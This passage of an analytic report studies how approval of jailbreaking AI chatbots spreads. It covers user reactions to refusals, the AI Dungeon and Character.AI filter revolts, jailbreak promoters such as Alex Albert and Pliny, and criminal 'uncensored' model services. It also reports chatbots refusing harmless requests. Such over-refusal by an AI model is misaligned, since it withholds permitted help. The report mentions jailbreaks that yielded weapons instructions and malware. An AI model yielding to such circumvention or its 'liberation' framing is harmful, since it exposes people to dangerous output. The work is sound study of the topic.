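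Several interviewees described refusals as a breach of a relationship. One felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot would not help during an online conflict. Another felt shame the first time a chatbot refused. A third mentioned that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what the system would do with what he had told it.

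Some of these reactions did not last. One user became angry and sad when a chatbot told him to seek help, but later thought it had done "the right thing". Another came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, though he still felt that nobody could help him. A third switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. In the survey, both users and professionals rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the immediate ones (4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral).

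Users who post a screenshot right after a refusal may be at their angriest. Their posts stay up after they calm down, and those who change their minds have little reason to go back and say so.

### Reactance

Being blocked can provoke what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away. Under the theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, a person must believe they were free to do something and then perceive a threat to that freedom. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or become angry with whoever forbade it. Seeing somebody else defy the restriction can also bring some relief, which may be why people who never try a jailbreak enjoy reading about one.

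Reactance would explain why users respond worse to ethical refusals than to technical ones. A refusal appears to restrict the user when the model could have answered, but not when it lacks the information, such as today's news. One of Tang's interviewees complained in terms close to Brehm's: "You're not supposed to limit our conversation."

However, ordinary disappointment would produce similar ratings, and none of these studies of refusals separated the two. Researchers could separate them by withholding the same answer from everyone, telling some participants that the system cannot provide it and others that it will not, and measuring whether the second group wants it more.

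The theory also predicts that people react more strongly to losing a freedom than to never having had it. A company that adds a filter to a popular product should therefore expect more anger than one that launched with the same filter. AI Dungeon is a rough test of this prediction.

### The revolt at AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that the company Latitude released in 2019. A player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020 the game used OpenAI's GPT-3 with few restrictions, and many players used it for erotic fiction.

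In spring 2021, Latitude and OpenAI had to deal with players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon producing sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found the stories and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately (*It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, 2021). *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's later account, says that Latitude had become aware of published stories of this kind and approached OpenAI. Latitude says it then had to choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence.

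Latitude built its own filter in a hurry and switched it on in late April. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could set off a warning. Latitude's automated system also banned some players by mistake, and others lost their accounts over passages the AI had written. Players later found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude then found more in OpenAI's underlying model.

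Many players were at least as angry about privacy. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes Latitude's policy of having staff review private stories that the filter flagged. If a flag appeared correct, moderators might look at the player's other stories. Around the same time, a player revealed a security flaw that had made every story publicly accessible. He analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%.

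AI Dungeon players filled the game's Reddit and Discord communities with irate memes and claims that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Utah Business, in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, reported that the game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Refusals quickly produced a shared attitude because thousands of people met the same filter in the same week and could discuss it on Reddit and Discord.

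Some players left. NovelAI, a rival writing service that launched around the time of the revolt, promised encrypted stories and "infinite freedom". CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing and was promoting its own services, reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users within three months. CoreWeave did not count how many came from AI Dungeon, but the timing suggests that the revolt helped. Other players turned to KoboldAI, open-source software that people can run on their own computers.

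Latitude ended human review of stories in August 2021. According to Techdirt, it also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them, though players then got slower, poorer service. Under a later policy, AI Dungeon does not moderate unpublished single-player stories. It restricts what the AI may write but does not penalize players when the AI reaches that limit.

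The revolt fits the prediction about lost freedom, but it does not show that lost freedom caused the anger, because Latitude introduced false alarms, mistaken bans and staff reading private erotica at the same time. Players might have accepted a more accurate filter that did not expose their stories to staff, even if it took away some of the same freedom.

### Protest at Character.AI

Users of Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to fictional characters, have objected to its limits on sexual content for years. The 2023 petition *Make Character AI Filter Free* called on the company to let people express themselves "without censorship" and collected 2,155 signatures. Another petition, which asked for an option to switch the filter off, gained more than 20,000 signatures in three months, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk*.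 By then, some early users were looking at less restricted services such as Chai.

The official Reddit forum did not allow discussion of the filter. According to Fanlore, a wiki written by fans, users responded by creating two unofficial forums, and in one of them they discussed ways around the filter. People who disliked the filter but would never have looked for a jailbreak may have encountered one there because they went there to complain.

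Later complaints went well beyond refusals. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* reported users saying that characters had become curt, less clever and unresponsive to romantic role-play. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* counted hundreds of posts saying the service had become useless. It listed five forums for resisting the company's changes or finding alternatives. It attributed the decline to the costs of running such services and growing regulation.

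When a product gets worse in several ways at once, users can easily blame the safeguards for all of it. None of these accounts measured how many users shared the anger. Twenty thousand signatures is a lot for a petition, but the signers may be a small share of a large service's users, and the petition did not count users who were content with the filter.

### How people excuse breaking a rule

Anger gives someone a motive for getting around a safeguard, but they may still need to persuade themselves that doing so is acceptable. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules and use justifications to suspend their guilt when they break one. They called these justifications techniques of neutralisation and described five. In the right-hand column, this report applies them to AI safeguards.

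| Technique | What the person claims | A matching argument about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of injury | The act does no real harm | Nobody is hurt |
| Denial of responsibility | Other people or circumstances are to blame | The information is public, so anyone who misuses it could have found it anyway |
| Denial of the victim | The target deserves it | The company broke its promises to us |
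| Condemnation of the condemners | The people enforcing the rule are worse | The company is a censor |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | A more important duty overrides the rule | Testing helps everyone |

The argument about public information fits least well, since it also denies that the act adds any harm. The others appear clearly in the revolts. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* quotes a player who asked how the filter would "actually protect any real person". The Character.AI petitioners condemned the company as a censor.

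Sykes and Matza believed that such justifications come before the act and make it possible. If they were right, forums matter a great deal, because a newcomer can find a ready-made justification there before trying to get around a safeguard. If people mostly invent their justifications afterwards, forums only make them feel better about what they have already done.

The closest evidence involving AI is about cheating. Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla, in *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, surveyed 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Students who accepted neutralising arguments were more likely to intend to misuse it, and this held for every technique studied. Severe penalties, certainty of shame and moral beliefs were associated with weaker intentions, but neutralisation had more influence than these deterrents. Men were more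 inclined than women to neutralise and less easily deterred.

As in the Singapore survey, the students had no safeguard to get around, and the link does not show whether the excuses or the intentions came first. The finding about shame is still suggestive, because a forum that applauds jailbreaks supplies excuses and removes the expectation of shame, at least among its own members.

### Whether the arguments are any good

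An argument that eases someone's conscience can also be correct. The user in Grosse and Ebert's survey who insisted "I was doing nothing wrong" after a chatbot misread a request may have been right.

The complaint about over-refusal has the best support. Pasch found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena, many of which concerned things like jokes or cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so 70% is not the rate of over-refusal, but some of these refusals were surely needless. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) describe a related fault in *Blind Refusal*, in which models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. They tested this with 1,290 generated queries, according to a piece of the same title in their lab's newsletter, Philosophy of Computing.

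When a model refuses a harmless request, the user has a good reason to rephrase it but much less reason to publish a general jailbreak, which works just as well on correct refusals.

The argument that nobody is hurt is most plausible for private fiction about adults. It is weaker for anything a user shares, since someone who posts a jailbreak does not control who copies it or how they use it. AI Dungeon's players had a stronger case when they objected to surveillance than when they objected to any limit on sexual content involving children.

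Much of what chatbots refuse to explain is available elsewhere. But a chatbot can also select the relevant parts, adapt them to a user's situation and correct the user's mistakes, which a web page does not do. The argument that information is already public therefore justifies stating an encyclopedia fact much better than it justifies patiently helping someone with a harmful project.

Calling a company a censor overlooks that users can switch to another company's model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that strict moderation by companies with proprietary models left room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. If every provider had to apply the same policy, the market could become more concentrated among those companies. The charge of censorship would then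 be stronger, because users who disagreed with the policy would have fewer alternatives. For now, those alternatives make the charge a weak justification for jailbreaking, though they also limit how much harm any one company's refusals can prevent.

The claim that testing helps everyone depends on what the tester does after finding a weakness. Reporting it privately gives the developer a chance to fix it before others exploit it. Posting it publicly shares the method with everyone at once, though developers read these posts too and may fix the weakness.

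Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Jailbreaking as a De-escalatory Peace Building Practise*, offer a more unusual defence of jailbreaking, as a response to social media accounts that secretly use language models to spread political propaganda. A user who suspects such an account can try to make it abandon its instructions and do something harmless and obviously out of character. If it does, everyone reading is warned that a language model is writing the posts. If a person is writing them, they argue, the worst result is some confusion.

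Day and colleagues provide no data on how well the trick works, and their main example is an unverified screenshot. They acknowledge that a bot could pass as human by resisting it. A person could also play along as a joke and be mistaken for a bot. Their moral point is sound in this case, because the user is exposing a deception and asking for nothing harmful. It does little to justify seeking dangerous output from an ordinary chatbot, where nobody is being deceived.

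### Testing limits for fun

Many people get around safeguards without any grievance. *Exploring early adopters' collaborative domestication of generative AI* (Heuser and Vulpius, 2026) studied two large Reddit forums, one about ChatGPT and the other about the image generator Midjourney, in the early period of public enthusiasm for generative AI. It identified jailbreaking, role-playing and playing "what if" as three forms of domestication, the process by which people fit a new technology into their lives.

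Heuser and Vulpius describe all three as playful, collaborative and mostly without a practical goal. Users learned what the systems were like by trying things together, and created new kinds of content as they went. Inie and colleagues found something similar in their interviews with individual jailbreakers, but Heuser and Vulpius treat jailbreaking as a community activity.

Play may spread a norm more easily than anger does. A person who tries a jailbreak because it looks fun doesn't need to feel wronged and has no guilt to neutralise. Jokes also reach people who would skip a complaint. Someone who laughs at a chatbot's clumsy refusal may absorb the idea that refusals are ridiculous without anyone arguing for it.

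That last step is an inference, since an ethnography of what people post cannot show what readers take away. The forums were also full of early adopters who were still finding out what the technology would do. Later users who want a chatbot for work may find the game less interesting.

### Refusals that users accept

Users do not want chatbots to grant every request. In Zheng's experiment, people rated direct refusals of their own requests as more appropriate, by about one point, when they were playing a malicious role. They still rated a full answer higher than a refusal.

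Chatbot Arena's voters also judged refusals somewhat less harshly when the request was harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% when OpenAI's tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it had not. The rest were ties. Some of this difference may not reflect approval of the refusals, because two models are more likely to both refuse a request when it is plainly harmful, which leaves the voter with no answer to prefer.

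Refusals also won more often when the tool had flagged a request for help with illegal activity (15% of the time) than when it had flagged sexual or violent content (5%). The sexual category contained just 42 refusals, so its figure is imprecise, but the pattern matches the revolts, in which people mostly defended fiction and erotica.

Some AI Dungeon players had asked for limits long before the filter arrived. Within days of the game's launch, several had sent Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and others posted warnings that the AI sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. During the revolt, a player called Mimi and others told Wired that they understood why the company would police public stories, but they objected to it reading private ones.

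## The people and companies who promote circumvention

Most people who resent a filter complain about it once, if at all, but a few start forums, collect other people's jailbreaks, write newsletters or sell an unfiltered product. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) used the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who try to change social norms. His theory concerns smoking, recycling and political regimes, so it applies to jailbreakers only by analogy.

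### How a few people can shift a norm

Sunstein argues that people often follow norms they dislike because they fear disapproval. Many would welcome a change but would rather someone else risk asking for it. A norm entrepreneur can use this discontent by signalling a commitment to change, building a coalition and making the old norm easier to defy. Defying it becomes easier still as more people speak up, until those who keep to the old norm attract disapproval instead. On this account, apartheid and communist rule in Eastern Europe ended faster than anyone expected because so many people had been hiding their opposition.

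One of Sunstein's smaller examples is closer to jailbreaking because it concerns what looks cool. Posters in Harlem subways showed a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man lighting a cigarette for a black child. Smoking among black American teenagers fell to about a quarter of its former level in a decade, while the rate among white teenagers barely changed. Changing fashion seems to explain part of the difference, and the campaign may have helped, though the timing alone cannot prove it. The posters made the smoker look like a dupe instead of a rebel. A promoter of jailbreaking can reverse this contrast by making people who accept a refusal look like dupes.

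Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the life of a norm into three stages, drawing mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. A cascade may follow as the second stage, in which early adopters press the rest through praise, ridicule and sanctions, and latecomers conform partly because they want to belong and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

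Norms can spread at an uneven pace, as women's suffrage did. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, even where no domestic movement was pressing for it. Many new norms never reach such a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that those that do rarely reach it before a third of countries have adopted them. They also say that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

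The figure of one third should apply only to states, because a government formally accepts or rejects a treaty, whereas a forum's members come and go and most never declare a position. The stages are still a useful rough guide. Members of a forum devoted to jailbreaks may have stopped asking whether getting around a safeguard is acceptable, which would put that community in the third stage. Among chatbot users in general, the idea that circumvention deserves admiration is probably still in the first stage.

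### An audience, a frame and a reward

People who promote a norm need what Finnemore and Sikkink call an organisational platform, and the two point out that the platform affects the message. World Bank economists, for example, resisted anti-poverty norms when they could not quantify the benefits. For a jailbreaker, the platform is usually a social media account, a newsletter or a website. A website that ranks jailbreaks by whether they work will tend to draw attention to effectiveness and away from whether anyone should use them.

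Promoters also need a frame, a description of circumvention that makes it look right. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice female circumcision. The common terms for circumvention already favour it. "Jailbreak" suggests an escape, "uncensored" suggests that someone was suppressing the truth, and "red teaming" suggests a service to the developer. The same act can fit all three descriptions, and a newcomer who learns one of these terms also picks up some of the judgement it carries.

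People promote norms for different reasons. Suffragettes risked prison, and Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such actions without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in a cause. They add that a norm always looks good to those who promote it, as slavery did to many slaveholders, so outsiders can learn little about a norm's merits from its promoters' sincerity. Jailbreakers risk less than suffragettes did, mainly losing an account, and can hope for more ordinary rewards such as entertainment, followers and a job.

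### What the early jailbreakers wanted

The best evidence on these rewards comes from 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues recorded in December 2022 and January 2023, totaling nearly 27 hours.

One participant, who had done improvised comedy, saw it as play to try something, publish it and talk to the people who responded. Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. The reward was this attention and did not depend on getting harmful output.

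Others had a point to make, including one participant who wanted people to understand that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control and that a clever opponent could break it at once. Several thought the press should worry less about rude replies, which hurt nobody if only the user sees them, and more about automated hacking, which could hurt many people. Some had professional motives, including one man who gave what he called the "banal" answer that he wanted somebody to hire him.

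The participants described mostly minor downsides. A typical attempt took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon, and one participant said he would get "trapped" for an hour or two in something he had not meant to try. One man had a worse experience while testing a chatbot designed as a counsellor. When he described some everyday problems, it replied that he should probably kill himself.

Only one participant recalled any negative feedback about what he posted online, a single objection that he was turning jailbreaks into a new craze by publicising them. This near-absence of criticism fits poorly with Sunstein's account of people breaking free from a norm they had secretly disliked, because the early jailbreakers faced little public disapproval, at least from the people who replied to them. Jailbreaking was so new that most people had not yet formed an attitude to it, and the early jailbreakers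 were giving them one.

Inie and colleagues call the few most prolific posters "superusers". One participant estimated that the active core was at most about a dozen people on Twitter, who shared ideas in group chats and built on one another's jokes. People could also become prominent by collecting jailbreaks rather than inventing them. A participant with a well-known blog post said he had mostly gathered other people's examples and added comments. When knowledge is scattered across screenshots, the person who collects it decides what newcomers see first. Even a professional red team that started with a framework from academic research ended up copying how Twitter users worked.

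The participants disagreed on what to call the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and only two said jailbreaking, while others preferred terms such as alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers chose red teaming, partly because the people they interviewed meant no harm and shared their work openly, and then included both traits in their definition. Their conclusion that red teaming is non-malicious is therefore partly true by definition and does not extend to everyone who jailbreaks a chatbot.

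The researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. One interviewee also joined the team to help analyse the data. Recruiting the most visible people is a reasonable way to study leaders, but the sample includes few, if any, people who only read and copied what others posted. The interviews therefore show how prominent jailbreakers understood themselves, but not whether they changed how anyone else thought about safeguards.

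### Alex Albert and Jailbreak Chat

Alex Albert quickly gained an audience by collecting jailbreaks. In the summer of 2022, he was a computer science student at the University of Washington, where he and his friends got GPT-3 to say funny things. After ChatGPT came out, he discovered Reddit forums about jailbreaking and began posting there. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, that he found the forums disorganised, so in early 2023 he built a website, Jailbreak Chat, for his own jailbreaks and others from across the web. Visitors could add jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked. His newsletter, The Prompt Report, had several thousand followers by April.

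Albert usually explained his jailbreaking by saying it was fun. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, quotes him comparing a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level. The same article gives jailbreaking a respectable history by citing a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, who traced it back to the people who manipulated telephone networks in the 1950s. The podcast's title went further and called jailbreaking a public service. Journalists and interviewers thus helped make jailbreaking look admirable.

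More seriously, Albert wanted jailbreaks to "push back" against OpenAI's training, which he thought had made its models blander and less capable. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that people without a doctorate or a job at OpenAI wrongly assumed they couldn't influence AI, when they could at least "cause the ripple". He was telling people who feel powerless that acting is worthwhile, which is close to what Sunstein says an entrepreneur does.

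Albert was content for models to block requests about killing people, making illegal drugs and other things that society had clearly outlawed, and wanted users to have more control over the rest. But Metz reports that Albert had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, and that a visitor to his site had sent him one that produced instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Albert may have regarded such requests as tests of whether a jailbreak worked. Because the jailbreaks published on his site were general-purpose, he could not hold visitors to the limits he accepted.

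OpenAI's reaction was mixed. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban those who kept breaking its rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. When OpenAI launched a bug bounty that excluded jailbreaks, Albert noticed the inconsistency and wondered whether the praise was sincere. Still, public recognition from the company whose safeguards he was defeating must have been a considerable reward for a student with a website.

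Albert (2023) announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, on 30 June 2023, that he had joined Anthropic. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, recorded more than a year after his first appearance, introduces him as the company's developer relations lead, and a speaker biography from the conference organiser AI Engineer says that he leads Claude Relations. The biography also says that his interest in "adversarial model testing" began with Jailbreak Chat, though in 2023 he had described the same activity as a game.

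In his announcement, he did not credit the website with getting him the job, but other jailbreakers could easily conclude that it had helped. That could have made publishing jailbreaks more attractive to them as a possible route to a career. The move also brought a popular organiser into a company that builds safeguards, and he told his readers that the newsletter would no longer appear in the same form.

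### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, the best-known promoter in recent years, has kept his real name secret. He posts jailbreaks soon after new models appear and declares the models "liberated". The word implies that a restricted model is a prisoner and that whoever defeats the restrictions is its rescuer. It also makes a serious moral claim sound like a joke, so followers can enjoy it without deciding whether they believe it.

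There is little public information about what Pliny has gained from his work. *the man who breaks every ai in hours*, a post on a personal blog, says that he had no background in software engineering and that *TIME* included him in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It also says that the investor Marc Andreessen gave him an unrestricted grant and that he has done short-term red-teaming work. The post is admiring, and it is weak evidence for the grant and the red-teaming work. If the post is right, Pliny has received money and prestige while staying independent, whereas Albert took a job.

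Anthropic publicly disputed one of Pliny's claims in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with separate classifiers for high-risk subjects such as hacking and chemical weapons. Pliny soon announced that he had got past the model's safeguards, and he posted screenshots and what he said were its internal instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* summarises the company's reply to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Anthropic said that some of the output had not come from Fable 5 and that other examples contained general information that was already public. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

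Part of the disagreement was over the word "jailbreak". Anthropic counted a method as a jailbreak only if it defeated the model's core safeguards and gave meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* contrasts this kind of strict standard with the one security researchers often use, which counts any method that produces restricted output, even if it works only some of the time. Under the broader definition, a user who gets past the model's trained refusals has jailbroken it even if the classifiers would have stopped anything worse. Anthropic's standard is more useful for judging danger. Output from another model would not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5 under either definition, but outsiders did not have the evidence to check the accusation that the output came from another model.

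Whether a claimed circumvention is real may matter little to the spread of the norm. An announcement that someone broke the newest model's safeguards within days of its release supports the belief that safeguards always fail and that skilled people always attack them. Followers who see the announcement but miss the rebuttal will keep that belief, and those who see both may side with the person they admire. Repeated false claims would presumably damage that person's standing among experts who test them, but most readers will not test them.

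### A leader who holds something back

In July 2026 Pliny said he was withholding a method because he feared more bans on models. The US government had forced the suspension of Fable 5 the month before, though not necessarily because of him. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), said the government's report on a Fable jailbreak described IT specialists asking the model to find and fix bugs.

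Pliny said he held back because he feared that users would lose access to models, and his followers already care about that access. He could therefore recommend restraint without conceding that developers had been right about safeguards. Similarly, Finnemore and Sikkink describe how the founders of the Red Cross persuaded military commanders that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning wars, without asking them to stop fighting.

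A developer would struggle to make the same argument to jailbreakers, who would suspect the company of protecting its business. Hearing it from Pliny might lead them to see withholding a jailbreak as good judgement, when they had previously seen it as cowardice or selfishness. In Bicchieri's terms, he was suggesting an exception to the expectation that members share what they find. Leaders who gained their standing by breaking rules can therefore promote restraint where the rule-makers have little credibility.

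This restraint has limits. A person who announces that he has an unpublished method still gets credit for finding it and reveals that the safeguard can be beaten, which may encourage others to look for a way. His reason for withholding the method also depends on the threat of bans. If that threat faded, or if a method seemed unlikely to lead to a ban, the same reasoning would favour publication even if the method could do serious harm. A promoter who held back out of concern for possible victims would have a more durable reason, but might have a smaller audience.

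### Selling the absence of refusals

Companies can promote circumvention without teaching anyone a jailbreak, by offering a model that refuses less and advertising reasons to want one. An early example was NovelAI's promise of "infinite freedom" to the writers leaving AI Dungeon. The promise suited these customers, most of whom wanted to write fiction without a company reading it, and subscribing to a rival service breaks no rules.

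Established developers also compete to refuse less, though they usually aim to remove over-refusals while keeping the safeguards against serious harm. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that Altman, who heads the company that trained the refusals, himself disliked being scolded by a model, so contempt for refusals is unlikely to be confined to jailbreak forums. Saying that a safeguard works badly is different from saying that safeguards are illegitimate, but a slogan about fewer refusals can easily blur the difference.

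Some criminals sell access to AI models that have no safeguards. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that researchers at the security company Sophos found in August 2026. Its advertisement promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" and presented the service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The selling point was reliability, since a jailbreak of another company's model stops working when the developer fixes it, whereas a seller who runs a model without safeguards controls the whole service.

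The seller advertised the subscriptions under different names and prices on the hacking forum and the service's own website. On the forum, they were called Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness and cost $35, $55 and $75 a month. On the website, they were called Junior, Middle and Pro and cost about $22, $35 and $47. Sophos did not explain the discrepancy, but the forum names were plausibly meant to appeal to people who enjoy transgression, and the website names to make a tool for crime look like ordinary office software.

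Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware and received source code, which the researchers did not run. They could not verify the seller's claim to have built its own model, and suspected, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If so, customers were paying mostly for convenience and the brand name.

Commercial sellers and hobbyists both benefit when people despise refusals, but hobbyists gain status by giving jailbreaks away, while sellers must compete with every free jailbreak that works. Sellers benefit when developers fix free jailbreaks and frustrated users look for something dependable. They need buyers to pay, but not to approve of one another. An advertisement like the one for Luciferus shows what its author expected to appeal to forum members, but without sales figures or members' reactions, it is weak evidence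 of what they believe.

### Whether leaders create the norm

There is a good case that enthusiasm for jailbreaking comes before its leaders, although the person who accused one of the early jailbreakers of starting a craze assumed that leaders create it. Inie and colleagues note that failures became public within hours of each major company's release of a new model, too soon for anyone to have needed persuading. Albert was playing with GPT-3 before he found a forum, and the forums existed before his website. Refusals also annoy plenty of people who have never heard of Pliny. Popular accounts may be popular because they express what their readers already think, in which case someone else would replace any that stopped posting.

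Leaders probably have less influence on whether users want to get around a refusal than on what users think doing so means. A user who has just had a harmless request refused does not need a leader to try again. But whether they see the second attempt as a game, a protest or a public service may depend a good deal on whose posts they read. Sunstein is cautious about individual influence even over what an act means, since no single person can decide whether smoking looks daring, and an interpretation catches on only if many others repeat it.

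Leaders can also change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. Jailbreak Chat made jailbreaks easier to find and copy, so more people may have used them simply because it took less effort. A rise in jailbreaking after the site opened would not show that Albert had persuaded anyone that jailbreaking was admirable.

Research on women's suffrage suggests a way to tell whether a leader spreads contempt for refusals or expresses a reaction users already share. Researchers knew when each country had changed its law and whether it had a strong women's movement at the time, so they could see that local campaigners mattered most before 1930 and foreign examples mattered more afterwards. A similar study of jailbreaking would need dated posts from many forums, including some whose members paid no attention to the leader. If contempt for refusals grew first among the leader's followers and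 reached other forums later, that would suggest the leader had influenced them. If it grew everywhere at once, perhaps after a popular model began refusing more, the leader was more likely expressing a common reaction. These explanations are hard to separate because people who already dislike refusals are the most likely to follow someone who mocks refusals.

A leader's departure makes their influence somewhat easier to judge, because followers do not choose when it happens. Albert's move to Anthropic is a possible case. If his readers' attitudes to safeguards softened more than other jailbreakers' did in the following months, his influence is a likely reason. If their attitudes did not change, either the norm did not depend on him or other leaders had already taken over.

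Pliny's decision in July 2026 could be more revealing, because he departed from his usual practice while keeping his audience. If his followers take their standards from him, more of them should start withholding methods or approving of others who do. If he only voices what they already believe, they should criticise him or turn to somebody who still publishes. The threat of bans could have made jailbreakers more cautious anyway, so a fair comparison would need to include people who knew about the suspension of Fable 5 but had not heard about his decision.

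## How approval spreads through votes, thresholds and cascades

Even a famous jailbreaker needs others to join in, and many of them will first check who else has. When people watch one another, small accidents of timing can matter as much as what the members want. Most of the research comes from outside AI, from experiments with songs, news comments and health websites and from records of cheating in video games. Only the voting records of Jailbreak Chat and some reporting on a Telegram group concern people who share ways around AI safeguards.

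### Thresholds

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains the idea with a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagines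 newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r = F(r). In the first crowd that happens at 100%, and in the second at 1%.

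Posting a jailbreak under one's own account fits this model fairly well. The poster may lose access to the chatbot, or be embarrassed if a colleague recognises the username. Both risks probably shrink as more people post, since each post stands out less. A hobbyist who wants attention might have a threshold of zero, while someone who needs the chatbot for work might wait until fifty others have posted.

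If a forum's 100 members each had a different threshold from 0 to 99, all of them would end up posting. If the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one member would post. The thresholds differ for only one member, but a visitor would conclude that the first forum approves of jailbreaking and the second does not. Even in the first forum, the last member to post would have kept quiet if one other person had. The second forum could also change quickly if another person with a threshold of 0 joined. The two posters would prompt the two members with a threshold of 2 to post, and everyone else would follow.

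Members can respond only to what they see. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, 20% had tried a jailbreak, but 71% of the people posting in the forum had. A reader who was waiting for half of all users to try one might think they already had.

The model leaves out how people form their preferences, so it can explain why members who were already willing to post start doing so, but not why anyone comes to think jailbreaking is right.

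Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, object that real people do not wait for an exact number of others to act. They gave each simulated person a probability of acting that was low well below the threshold, 50% at the threshold and close to certain well above it. At one of the noise levels they tested, people departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. This randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's example, because somebody would eventually act early and close the gap. It could also start a cascade in a group with no instigator, such as one where everybody is waiting for one other person to act.

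These effects became stronger as groups grew. In a forum with thousands of members, some people will post on a whim, so one missing enthusiast probably matters little. The original example is more plausible for a private chat with thirty members. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of activity that does not reflect what its members want.

### Information cascades

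People in a threshold model want enough others to have acted before they act themselves. They may also copy others because they think the others know something they don't. In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices instead of following their own evidence. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published an influential account of such cascades in 1992.

Suppose members of a new forum are trying to work out whether a certain kind of jailbreak is acceptable there. Each has some private evidence, perhaps a conversation with a moderator, that is right 70% of the time. They give their opinions in turn, and each can see earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. At the start, "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are equally likely, and anyone who is undecided follows their own evidence.

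The first member says "acceptable", so their evidence must have been favourable. The second also says "acceptable". If the second member's evidence had been unfavourable, it would have cancelled out the first opinion, and the second member would have been undecided and said "unacceptable". Everyone can therefore infer that both members had favourable evidence.

The third member's own evidence says "unacceptable". Each piece of favourable evidence multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 7/3 (70% divided by 30%), and each unfavourable piece multiplies them by 3/7. The odds are now

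7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

which is a probability of 0.7. The third member sensibly says "acceptable", against their own evidence. The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have said the same thing either way, and so is in the same position. A thousand more members could agree without adding any information to what the first two knew.

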